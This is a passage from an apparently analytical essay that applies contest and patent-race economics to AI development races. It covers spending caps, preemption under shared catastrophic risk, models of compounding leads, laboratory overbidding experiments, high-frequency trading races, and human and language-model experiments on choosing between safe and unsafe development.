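A cap raises average total spending only in a narrow range, between 18.75 and 25. A cap between 25 and 50 leaves the total at 37.5, the same as with no cap. Just below 25, the total jumps to nearly 50. It then falls as the cap is lowered, and below 18.75 it is less than with no cap. If both developers valued the prize at 100, any cap below 50 would lower the total, because without a cap they would spend 100 between them on average.

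Under proportional shares, capping both developers' spending lowers the total even if they value the prize differently. With valuations of 100 and 50 and a cap of 20, the stronger developer spends 20 instead of 22.2. The weaker one raises its spending from 11.1 to 11.6, but the total still falls from 33.3 to 31.6.

A cap can have a third result if developers can exceed it by paying more. The economists Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein found that a cap has no effect if the cost of lobbying rises smoothly as players go past it, and Che and Gale replied to them in 2006. Suppose a regulator charges developers a fee that increases with the computing power they use beyond some limit. If both face the same fee schedule, the one that pays more in total, fees included, still gets the more capable system and wins. They therefore spend as much as before, an average of 37.5 in total with valuations of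 100 and 50. But part of the money now goes on fees, so it buys less capability. If the aim is to slow capability rather than save developers money, such a fee could work where a strict cap would backfire.

How much a regulator should worry about strict caps depends on what it knows. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that a lower cap may raise spending for particular valuations, but always lowers expected total spending when the valuations aren't yet known. A regulator that knows one developer is well ahead can't rely on this average, because the cap could raise spending in that particular case.

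In all these contests, developers keep whatever they don't spend. In a Colonel Blotto game, by contrast, two players divide fixed budgets among several contests, and leftover money is worth nothing, so they can spend everything and only have to decide where. Paarporn and Marden trace the first version to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. Players generally have to randomise, because an opponent who could predict the division would exploit it. Chips that a developer already owns are a little like such a budget. If the developer can't sell them or rent them out, their purchase price no longer gives it a reason to leave any idle, although electricity and staff still cost money.

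### Rewards based on the gap

Under Tullock's rule, a developer that spends 20 against 10 gets the same share as one that spends 200 against 100. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, proposed a rule in which the difference matters instead of the ratio. If two developers have capabilities x and y, the first one's share is

1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y))),

where k measures decisiveness. With k at 0.1, a lead of 10 brings about 73% of the prize, whether the capabilities are 20 and 10 or 200 and 190.

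Under Hirshleifer's difference rule, rivals may all spend nothing in equilibrium. This can't happen under Tullock's rule, because a player that spent a penny while the others spent nothing would take the whole prize. Under the difference rule, a penny's lead is worth almost nothing. Suppose the prize is 100 and each unit of capability costs 1. An extra unit is worth most when the two developers are level, and even then it adds only 25 × k to a developer's expected winnings. If k is 0.03, that is 0.75, which is less than the unit costs, so both developers spend nothing.

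If k is above 0.04 and the developers are tied, an extra unit of capability brings in more than it costs, however high both already are. With k at 0.1, each developer would like a lead of about 21, so they push each other upwards until one does better by giving up, and no fixed pair of choices is stable. If neither can go above 45, both go to 45. The same knife-edge appeared earlier with constant costs. With rising costs, both can again stop at an intermediate level. For example, if a capability of x costs x²/200 and k is 0.02, both stop at 50 and each keeps 37.5.

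Corchón objects that rules based on differences depend on the units of measurement. A lead of one dollar is also a lead of a hundred cents, but the formula gives different results for the two unless one adjusts k. The objection is strongest when x is money, but capability may have a more natural scale on which differences are what matter.

The two rules can describe the same contest, one in terms of capability and the other in terms of spending. Suppose a lead of one step in capability brings a developer twice its rival's share, and each step takes twice as much spending as the last. Doubling its spending then doubles a developer's share relative to its rival's, which is Tullock's rule with a at 1. If each step takes four times as much spending as the last, a is 0.5, and two equal rivals spend 12.5 each on a prize of 100. If each step takes twice as much spending but brings eight times the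 rival's share, a is 3, and both rivals would spend right up to any ceiling below 50.

How decisive spending is thus depends on how strongly customers respond to a gap in capability and how much it costs to open one. Even when customers flock to the best system, developers may stop well short of their limits if a noticeable lead is very expensive.

### When effort changes the prize

Spending on AI may also enlarge the prize, for instance by making AI useful to more customers. Corchón includes a model in which the prize has a fixed part and a part that grows with the players' efforts. Suppose two developers compete for a prize whose fixed part is 100, and each unit they spend adds 0.5 to it. If they share the prize in proportion to their spending, each developer gets back the 0.5 that each of its own units adds. The net cost of a unit is then only 0.5, so each developer spends 50 instead of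 25. The prize grows to 150, and each developer keeps 25 after its spending, the same as when the prize was fixed, although their systems have twice the capability.

If each unit of spending added 1 or more to the prize, developers would spend all they had, even under proportional shares, where rivals normally stop well short. Corchón rules this out by assuming that effort eventually costs more than it adds to the prize. Whether developers reach their limits can therefore depend as much on how fast the market grows with their spending as on how strongly it favors the leader.

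One player's effort can also change what the prize is worth to the other, which economists call a spillover. When two donors compete for a politician's favour, for example, each donation makes the politician more likely to be in office and able to reward either of them. Similarly, research that one AI developer publishes may make a rival's product more valuable, while a price war may reduce the value of winning. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, analyse all-pay contests of this kind. They find that a two-player contest always has exactly one equilibrium, in which the players randomise their effort.

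Betto and Thomas also find that a player with higher costs and a lower valuation sometimes earns more than its opponent, which can't happen in an ordinary all-pay auction. In some cases, players would gain by committing to a costlier technology. Lowering a weaker contestant's costs can therefore leave it worse off. Similarly, a subsidy for a lagging AI developer might not help it, at least if each side's investment strongly affects what the other stands to win.

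### An AGI race as an all-pay contest

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model the race as an all-pay contest in which teams invest in research and the winner takes everything. They conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part. Because AGI is so difficult to build, they think the number of competing teams is unlikely ever to be very large.

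This is the same effect that keeps weaker players out of other all-pay auctions. It means that competition can be intense even in a small field. Two equal developers together spend as much of the prize as ten would, although two very unequal ones may race much less hard. Judging how hard the remaining teams will race therefore requires knowing how evenly matched they are, as well as how many there are.

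Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize, a reward for an outcome short of AGI. They find that it would raise the quality of research but also make it more likely that some team finds the dominant AGI application, and so make public control more urgent. An intermediate prize need not have this effect. Suppose two rivals' chances of winning are proportional to their spending, and the winner gets 100 and the loser 40. They are competing only for the difference of 60, so each spends 15 instead of the 25 it would spend if the loser got nothing. The effect depends on whether the smaller reward is a consolation for losing or a return on research that also brings AGI closer.

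To reduce the danger from an AGI hostile to human interests, Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and public procurement, in which the government buys AI innovations. They expect these measures to lower the teams' payoffs, raise the amount of research needed to compete, and encourage cooperation.

The tax could lower or raise total spending, depending on its design. In the all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 50, a tax that takes a fifth of the prize from either winner lowers average total spending by a fifth, from 37.5 to 30. But a tax that falls only on the leader, cutting its valuation from 100 to 60, raises average total spending to about 46, because it brings the rivals' valuations closer together. The case for an equal tax also depends on the prize being money. If a state expects AGI to bring it military dominance, a tax on profits takes away only a small part of what it is racing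 for.

### The rules compared

In the table below, two rivals compete and each unit of spending costs 1. Both value the prize at 100 unless the table gives other valuations. Dissipation is average total spending as a percentage of 100.

| Reward rule | Equilibrium without a limit | Dissipation | Effect of a resource limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares (a = 1) | Interior: both spend 25 | 50% | Below 25, both spend up to the limit and the total falls |
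| Shares follow the square of spending (a = 2) | Interior: both spend 50 | 100% | Below 50, both spend up to the limit and the total falls |
| Shares follow the cube of spending (a = 3) | Both randomise | 100% | Below 50, both spend up to the limit and the total falls |
| Higher spender takes everything | Both randomise between 0 and 100 | 100% | Below 50, both spend up to the limit and the total falls |
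| Proportional shares, valuations 100 and 50 | Interior: 22.2 and 11.1 | 33.3% | Below 22.2, the total falls, though the weaker rival may spend slightly more |
| Higher spender takes everything, valuations 100 and 50 | Both randomise up to 50; the weaker spends nothing half the time | 37.5% | Between 18.75 and 25, both spend up to the limit and the total rises; below 18.75, the total falls |
| Difference rule, k = 0.03 | Both spend nothing | 0% | None |
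| Difference rule, k = 0.1 | No fixed pair of choices is stable | At most 100% | With a limit of 45, both spend 45 |

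## Races that unfold over time

Developers may also compete to reach a goal first, and they can change pace as they learn how their rivals are doing. Each developer's speed then depends partly on the size of the prize, but it can also depend on how the developer pays for research.

### Paying once or paying until someone wins

In a model by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, identical firms race to make the same discovery. Each firm pays an amount x at the start, which buys a success rate h(x), roughly its chance of making the discovery in any given year if nobody has made it yet. The first to succeed gets a prize worth V at that moment, and the others get nothing. If q is the combined success rate of a firm's rivals and r is the rate at which it discounts the future, its expected payoff is

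Vh/(q + h + r) − x.

The firm stops adding to x when one more unit brings in what it costs:

Vh′(q + r)/(q + h + r)² = 1.

Without r, this would be a one-shot contest for shares of a prize, with h in place of spending. With more rivals, someone else is more likely to win, so an extra unit of research brings in less but costs the same. Each firm therefore invests less.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure And Innovation*, change one assumption. Their firms pay x every year until somebody succeeds. Leaving aside a fixed entry fee, which doesn't affect the choice of x, a firm's expected payoff is

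(Vh − x)/(q + h + r),

and it chooses x so that

(q + r)(Vh′ − 1) = h − xh′.

If W is the firm's expected payoff, the same condition can be written as h′(V − W) = 1. An extra unit of annual spending raises the firm's chance of winning V, but winning also ends the race, so the firm gives up W. More rivals make W smaller, so the firm has less to lose by ending the race quickly and spends more each year.

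For example, suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10%, and a firm that spends x has a success rate of √x/20.

| Number of firms | Paid once: each firm's spending | Paid once: average years to discovery | Paid yearly: each firm's annual spending | Paid yearly: average years to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.8 |

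In both models, the discovery comes sooner when more firms compete. The models' predictions differ less on how much each firm spends than on how fast it works. When firms pay yearly, each firm works faster if it has more rivals, but its expected total cost, discounted to the start of the race, falls from 13.3 with two firms to 4.4 with ten because the race ends sooner.

Loury's result also has an exception. A firm invests more when its rivals speed up if its own success rate is higher than q + r. This can't happen in a race between identical firms, but it could describe a developer far ahead of weak rivals.

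AI developers pay in both ways. A data centre is mostly an up-front cost, while salaries, electricity and rented chips are yearly costs that a developer can stop paying if it loses the race. The more of its chips a developer rents, the more it resembles the firms in Lee and Wilde's model.

### Leaders and laggards

In both models, a firm that has worked for three years is no closer to success than on its first day, so no firm is ever ahead. Splitting the race into stages lets a firm get ahead by completing a stage before its rivals.

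Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two rounds. In each round, a developer's chance of winning is proportional to its spending in that round. The developers can work out how much to spend by reasoning backward from the final round. If each has won one round, the next round decides the prize, so each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25.

Now suppose one developer leads by one round to nil. If it wins the next round, it gets 100, and if it loses, the score is level and it expects 25, so it is competing for a difference of 75. The laggard gets nothing if it loses and expects 25 if it wins, so it is competing for only 25. The leader spends 14.1 and the laggard 4.7. Before the first round, becoming the leader is worth 65.6 more than becoming the laggard, so each developer spends 16.4.

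| Rounds won | First developer spends | Second developer spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The follower nearly gives up, and the leader eases off because it has little to fear. If neither could spend more than 20 in a round, they would reach that limit only at 1–1. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers found the same pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), in which progress depends partly on luck: the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

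A small lead can settle the race if the higher spender always wins the round. At 1–1, the two rivals would together expect to spend the full value of the prize, so neither would expect a net gain. A rival trailing 1–0 has no reason to spend anything trying to tie, so it drops out, and all the serious competition takes place in the first round. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole described this effect in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). If rivals can watch each other and progress is steady, a tiny head start may make the other firm quit. Harris and Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for a race without luck. From many positions, one player gives up at once and the other carries on as if it were alone.

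Fudenberg and his co-authors also showed that competition continues if the firm behind can jump ahead before the leader responds. If a new method made the first round irrelevant in the example, whoever won the next round would take the prize. The developer behind would then be competing for 100 instead of 25, and both developers would spend 25. Whether a lead in AI discourages rivals therefore depends on whether they must repeat the leader's steps or can skip them.

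Philippe Aghion and colleagues applied this reasoning to whole industries. Suppose a firm that is one step ahead earns 100, a firm behind earns nothing, and two level firms earn 40 each if they compete gently on price, or 5 each if they compete fiercely. A level firm then gains 95 by moving ahead when competition is fierce, compared with 60 when it is gentle. A firm that is behind gains only 5 by catching up, compared with 40. Fiercer competition thus encourages level firms to innovate but discourages firms that are behind. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), they found that patenting by British firms first rose and then fell as competition in their industry increased. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close. That fits the theory, though patents are an imperfect measure of innovation.

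### Deploying first at a loss

In these races, firms that drop out have no further losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) instead considers a race to AGI in which the loser also suffers if the winner's system causes a disaster.

Suppose AGI is worth V. Deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both developers lose D. The one that deploys second bears no deployment cost and gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

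first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares being first with being second. Tan assumes S is close to zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner lasting dominance over everyone else.

Suppose AGI is worth 20, the deployment cost is 8, the chance that AGI is safe is 80%, and each developer's loss from a disaster is 100. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and coming second has an expected payoff of −20. A developer that expects its rival to deploy does better by going first, even though its expected payoff is negative. If the disaster were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −32 and −40, and going first would still be better by 8.

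When S is zero, being first is better than being second if AGI is worth more than I/π, which is 10 here. Deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 35. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse disaster raises the upper limit and so widens the region.

The comparison leaves out the case where both developers wait, which would give each of them zero. At a value of 20, a developer that was sure its rival would hold off would do better to hold off too. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, since his players are already racing. Preemption models usually justify this assumption by backward induction. Once AGI is worth more than 35, deploying is better than waiting even if the rival holds off, so each developer expects the other to deploy by then. Each therefore wants to deploy slightly earlier, then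 slightly earlier still, back to the point where AGI is worth only 10. But this argument works only if somebody would eventually deploy without the threat of being preempted. If AGI were never going to be worth 35, both could keep waiting. Tan's thresholds also compare the two roles at a single moment, so they don't count what both developers would gain from another year of safety research, which makes AGI safer in his model.

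The size of the disaster no longer cancels out if a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. Going first then reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10, which exceeds the deployment cost of 8, so it would want to go first even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan concludes that a limited accident could speed up a race between developers who each trust themselves more than the other, because it would make people fear disaster more.

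Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice D, though he concedes that nobody could post that much money if D is the cost of global ruin. The other is to share the prize. His result depends heavily on how much of the prize the developer in second place can expect to get. In the example, the suicide region disappears once that share reaches about 42%.

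### When a lead feeds on itself

Whether second place is worth anything depends on whether a lead lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two economic blocs, one of which starts ahead in AI. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better technology makes wider deployment possible, and developers learn from deployment how to improve the technology. The resulting extra income pays for hardware, and a shortage of hardware limits deployment. Knowledge also spreads to the follower, which copies what works, and this counteracts the leader's advantage.

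When hardware is plentiful, and once the initial head start has faded, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change according to

dx/dt = βz − ax and dz/dt = ρx − bz,

where β and ρ measure how strongly each gap feeds the other, and a and b measure how fast each would close by itself. If a and b are positive, both gaps close when ab is greater than βρ. This is the same condition as in Richardson's arms race, applied to the two parts of one side's lead. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, a and b are 0.2 while β and ρ are 0.9. The product 0.04 is far below 0.81, so the lead grows even though each gap would shrink if left alone. In another, AI progress hits a wall, with a and b at 0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1, and the follower catches up.

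If *a* is negative, a technological lead helps the leader extend it, as might happen if AI systems became good at improving AI. The gap then grows no matter how weak the other links are.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the blocs tended back towards parity. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. When capital adjusted quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%.

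These shares depend mostly on the ranges chosen, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma let a vary evenly between −0.5 and 0.3, which assumes that a technological lead reinforces itself in about five-eighths of the draws. Those draws produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only about one in twenty of the remaining draws led to a gap that large, nearly always because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. The simulations are better evidence that a lead can become permanent without self-improving AI than that this is likely.

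They also suggest when a follower could still respond. Sytsma tested a package of measures to slow the leader's technology and hardware, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented 68% of the hundredfold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing technology, but only 6% of those that arose with it. Acting earlier helped, especially when technology was self-reinforcing.

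The blocs in this model respond in fixed ways rather than choosing how hard to race, so a follower never gives up or makes a special effort because it is far behind. The model implies that coming second matters little if leads fade, but if they compound, a few months' head start could be worth almost everything, which is close to what Tan assumes.

### Is there a finishing line?

American officials often talk about winning the AI race the way the United States won the space race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race had a clear end point, the Moon landing, and that the AI race has none. They argue that a country that gets ahead gains a temporary advantage, which it could make permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival.

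They also argue that going faster helps competitors catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies distilled its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

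Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. They attribute those leads to factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy, whereas they say AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change employers. But their AI examples show only how fast rivals copied particular methods, not whether rivals could match the leader's supply of chips.

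Self-improving AI might be another exception. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. Unless self-improvement is exponential, they expect competitors to catch up soon after starting to improve their own systems in the same way. But competitors would catch up only in relative terms. If two developers improve at the same steady pace and one started a year earlier, the ratio between their capabilities approaches one, but the later developer stays a year's progress behind. That gap matters if rewards depend on the difference in capability rather than the ratio.

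How much developers will spend at any one time depends on whether the race has a finishing line. Suppose being ahead is worth 10 a year and the discount rate is 10%, so being ahead for ever is worth 100. If a single contest with proportional shares settles who leads for good, each of two developers spends 25 on it at once. If they instead compete afresh every year for that year's 10, each spends 2.5 a year, which has the same present value over time as spending 25 once. But a developer that could spend at most 10 a year would reach its limit in the single contest and use only a quarter of it in each yearly one.

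Leaks reduce spending further. If each developer also gets half of the capability that its rival's spending buys, each spends only about 0.8 a year. But leaks also keep rivals level, which is when they race hardest. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), Aghion, Harris, Peter Howitt and Vickers found that a little imitation usually speeds up growth because it keeps firms close together, while too much slows growth by making innovation less rewarding.

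Tan's result would also be undermined if the second developer could catch up quickly. Suppose the first developer to deploy AGI earns all the profits until its rival copies the system, and the two then split them equally. With a discount rate of 10% and a delay of four months, like the one between o1 and R1, the second developer gets about 48% of the total value. That is above the 42% at which the suicide region disappeared in the example, and the region would return only if the lead lasted more than about 1.8 years. The calculation assumes that the leader can't use AGI to stop the copying, which people who expect lasting dominance dispute.

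Developers may race for a permanent lead even if they aren't sure that one can be won. Suppose two developers each think there is a one-in-five chance that this year's contest will permanently decide who leads. The prize is then worth 28 on average instead of 10, and each developer spends 7 instead of 2.5. They spend this much even if their belief is wrong, so governments and companies that talk of a race to be won can cause one, as Arbel and Tokson warn.

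## How people and firms behave in races for relative advantage

The models so far assume that players care only about their own average payoff and correctly work out their best response, but real people often do neither. Economists have tested the models by having volunteers compete for small prizes, and stock exchanges keep records of professional traders who race one another many times a day.

### Contests in the laboratory

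In the standard experiment, participants compete in a lottery under Tullock's rule with a = 1, so each one's chance of winning is proportional to their spending. The experimenter gives each participant some money to spend, called an endowment, and they usually play many rounds, often 30. When Millner and Pratt first ran this experiment in 1989, pairs competed for $8, so each participant should have spent $2. On average they spent significantly more.

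Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 such experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and in several experiments the average participant lost money. If two developers competing for a prize of 100 overspent by 72%, each would spend 43 instead of 25 and keep 7. They would spend 43 in equilibrium if a were about 1.7.

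The excess grows with the number of players. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The nine players together spent nearly three times what the prize was worth. From all 30 experiments, Sheremeta estimates an average excess of about 22% in two-player contests where each player's endowment equals the prize and opponents change from round to round.

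Participants also differ widely in how much they spend, although in equilibrium they should all spend the same. In one four-player contest for a prize of 80, the equilibrium was 15 each in every round, but some participants averaged far more than others, and individuals changed their own spending a great deal between rounds. People who dislike risk or losses tend to spend less. In another experiment, women spent 25% more than men on average, though both spent too much.

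### Why people overspend

Some of the overspending comes from mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium was for each to spend 22.5. Players had an endowment of 60 in some groups and 40 in others. The difference shouldn't have mattered, because both amounts are well above 22.5. But participants with 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those with 40 spent 21.0. These averages are close to the 30 and 20 that random choices would produce, though they don't prove that participants chose at random. Those with 60 were also richer, which may have made them more willing to spend. Still, the lower limit seems to have reduced spending, even though no rational player would have reached it.

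*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that across the 30 experiments, overspending first rises and then falls as the endowment, the money participants have to spend, grows relative to the prize.

With two players, wrong guesses about the rival can't explain overspending, because the best response to any guess is at most a quarter of the prize, which is the equilibrium amount. This argument fails with more players, although Sheremeta applies it to contests in general. In his four-player contest, someone who expected the other three to spend a total of 30 would do best to spend 30, which is more than the equilibrium amount of 22.5. Better evidence that wrong guesses don't explain overspending comes from contests in which participants see their rivals' spending before choosing their own, because they overspend there too.

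Many people also seem to enjoy winning. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta asked participants to compete for a prize worth nothing, and told them they would still have to pay whatever they spent. More than 40% spent something. Those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real one, though the correlation was modest, at 0.31. Some may have spent money because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, or because they were confused in both tasks.

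A third explanation is that participants want to do better than their rivals. Suppose a player subtracts half of the rival's payoff from their own when judging how well they did. A larger share of the prize then helps the player both by raising their own payoff and by lowering the rival's, so they behave as if a prize of 100 were worth 150. Two such players spend 37.5 each instead of 25. If they care only about the difference between their payoffs, they spend 50 each and use up the whole prize. In an experiment by Mago and colleagues, 67% of participants behaved as if they cared about relative payoffs, and 51% appeared to value winning for its own sake.

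Overspending may persist partly because it reduces a player's own average payoff only slightly. Against a rival who spends 25, a player who spends 43 keeps about 20 on average, compared with 25 at the best response, and that difference is hard to notice in a lottery. Players lose much more when both overspend.

### What experience changes

Participants spend less as they gain experience, but in the last rounds they usually still spend more than the equilibrium amount. Winning seems to slow this learning, because people who have just won tend to spend more in the next round. Fallucchi and colleagues found that information about rivals' spending reduced overspending in the long run, over 60 rounds.

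In an experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang, teams of two spent 25% less than individuals, perhaps because they caught each other's mistakes. People also spent less when they had earned their endowment than when it was a gift. Sharing the prize in proportion to spending, instead of holding a lottery, brought spending closer to equilibrium. This may have worked by making the game easier to understand or by removing the pleasure of winning outright.

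Letting rivals talk made the largest difference, because two contestants who could communicate usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In the standard contest, people spend more than the equilibrium amount when they choose separately, but they can spend far less than that if they can make a deal.

Overspending is less consistent in all-pay auctions. Sheremeta reports it there too, but experimenters have found it more reliably with three or more bidders than with two. Equal rivals in an all-pay auction only break even in equilibrium, so any overspending means they lose money on average. However, in tournaments where the highest output wins but output depends on luck as well as effort, average effort is close to what theory predicts.

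### Racing for a stale price

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose one firm is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when a price change on another exchange shows that the share is now worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its outdated offer, known as a stale quote, while others try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles requests one at a time, so if a buyer's request arrives first, that buyer gains 2p a share at the firm's expense.

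High-frequency trading firms may all see the same news at the same moment, so a firm profits from speed only if it is faster than the others. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race to the design of the exchanges. It found that competition had not made the trading opportunities smaller or rarer, and had only raised the speed a firm needed to capture them. If every firm halves its reaction time, the available profit and each firm's chance of winning it stay the same. But a firm that doesn't keep up stops winning, so they all keep investing in speed.

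These races were hard to measure because ordinary trading records leave out the losers. A firm that tries to buy at a stale price a moment too late doesn't change the exchange's list of offers, so the records don't include its attempt. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) instead used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include the exchange's replies to failed requests. They studied about 2.2 billion messages on 350 large companies' shares over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

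For each of the 100 largest companies, there were 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom. Extending the calculation to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending mainly on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race. The worldwide figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015 and leaves out markets such as currencies and government bonds.

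### Has trading speed reached a maximum?

The $5 billion is the prize that firms compete for, not what they spend on speed. But it limits their spending, because they would lose money on the races if together they spent much more than that every year. Large financial firms could raise more if it were worthwhile, so they probably spend less than they could afford, as in an interior equilibrium.

Trading speed has kept rising. Aquilina and colleagues note that traders measured the race in thousandths of a second about a decade before their paper, and in millionths and even billionths by 2021. Better technology can raise speed without raising spending, so the trading race best fits the claim that the level of capability keeps rising, even if no firm is spending as much as it can.

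A limit on one kind of speed can shift competition elsewhere without ending it. Trading firms can't send signals faster than light, so once a firm has a nearly straight microwave link between two cities, it can gain very little more on that stretch. Firms have therefore also competed over faster computer hardware and sites next to exchanges or on their roofs.

It is less clear how much of the prize the firms spend competing for it, because the exchange's messages don't include what anyone paid for faster equipment. The six leading firms might spend nearly all of their winnings on staying ahead, or they might make large profits because few others can match them.

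Budish and colleagues propose to make small leads almost worthless. An exchange would collect requests for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together in an auction, instead of handling them one at a time. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news arrived when it still had time to react before the auction and they did not, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, several firms would react in time, and the one offering the best price would win. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

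### People playing an AI race

Traders choose between speed and saving money, while AI developers may also choose between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this second choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

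What a company earned in each round:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and companies that tied split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk was proportional to how often it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. A company that finished behind got no prize but faced no risk of a setback.

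Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely if the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%. They found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who were more willing to take risks in a separate test would choose Unsafe more often, and the data didn't support this either.

The rules may explain the first result. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A company that also plays Safe throughout expects 59, made up of 9 from the rounds and half of the prize. If it plays Unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of a setback is 10%, so it expects about 99. At a maximum of 60%, it expects about 103. The incentive to move slightly ahead is therefore large and nearly the same in both versions, as long as the rival doesn't respond.

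People did respond to their rivals. When participants had played Safe in the last round and were level with their rival, their odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe as if the rival had played Safe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

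The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead slightly raised the estimated odds of playing Unsafe.

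Even if people who are behind do take more risks, fear of losing may not be the reason. A player who is certain to finish second earns 1.4 more per round by playing Unsafe and bears no risk of a setback, so self-interest alone would lead that player to choose Unsafe every time. Real AI races could be very different if an accident at a lagging developer would ruin it or harm everyone else. The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

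### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this race in groups of two to five. They first tested whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well but struggle to track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or changing only how they had to answer, could change their later choices.

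The models also differed in how they responded to their opponents and to being ahead or behind, even when they played Unsafe about equally often overall. The effect of adding players varied by model. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the results provide little evidence about how competing companies would act. They suggest that anyone who uses language models to simulate an AI race should first check that the models can follow the race.

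Evidence is even scarcer for the simpler contests. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, found no published comparison for Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

### From these races to large AI developers

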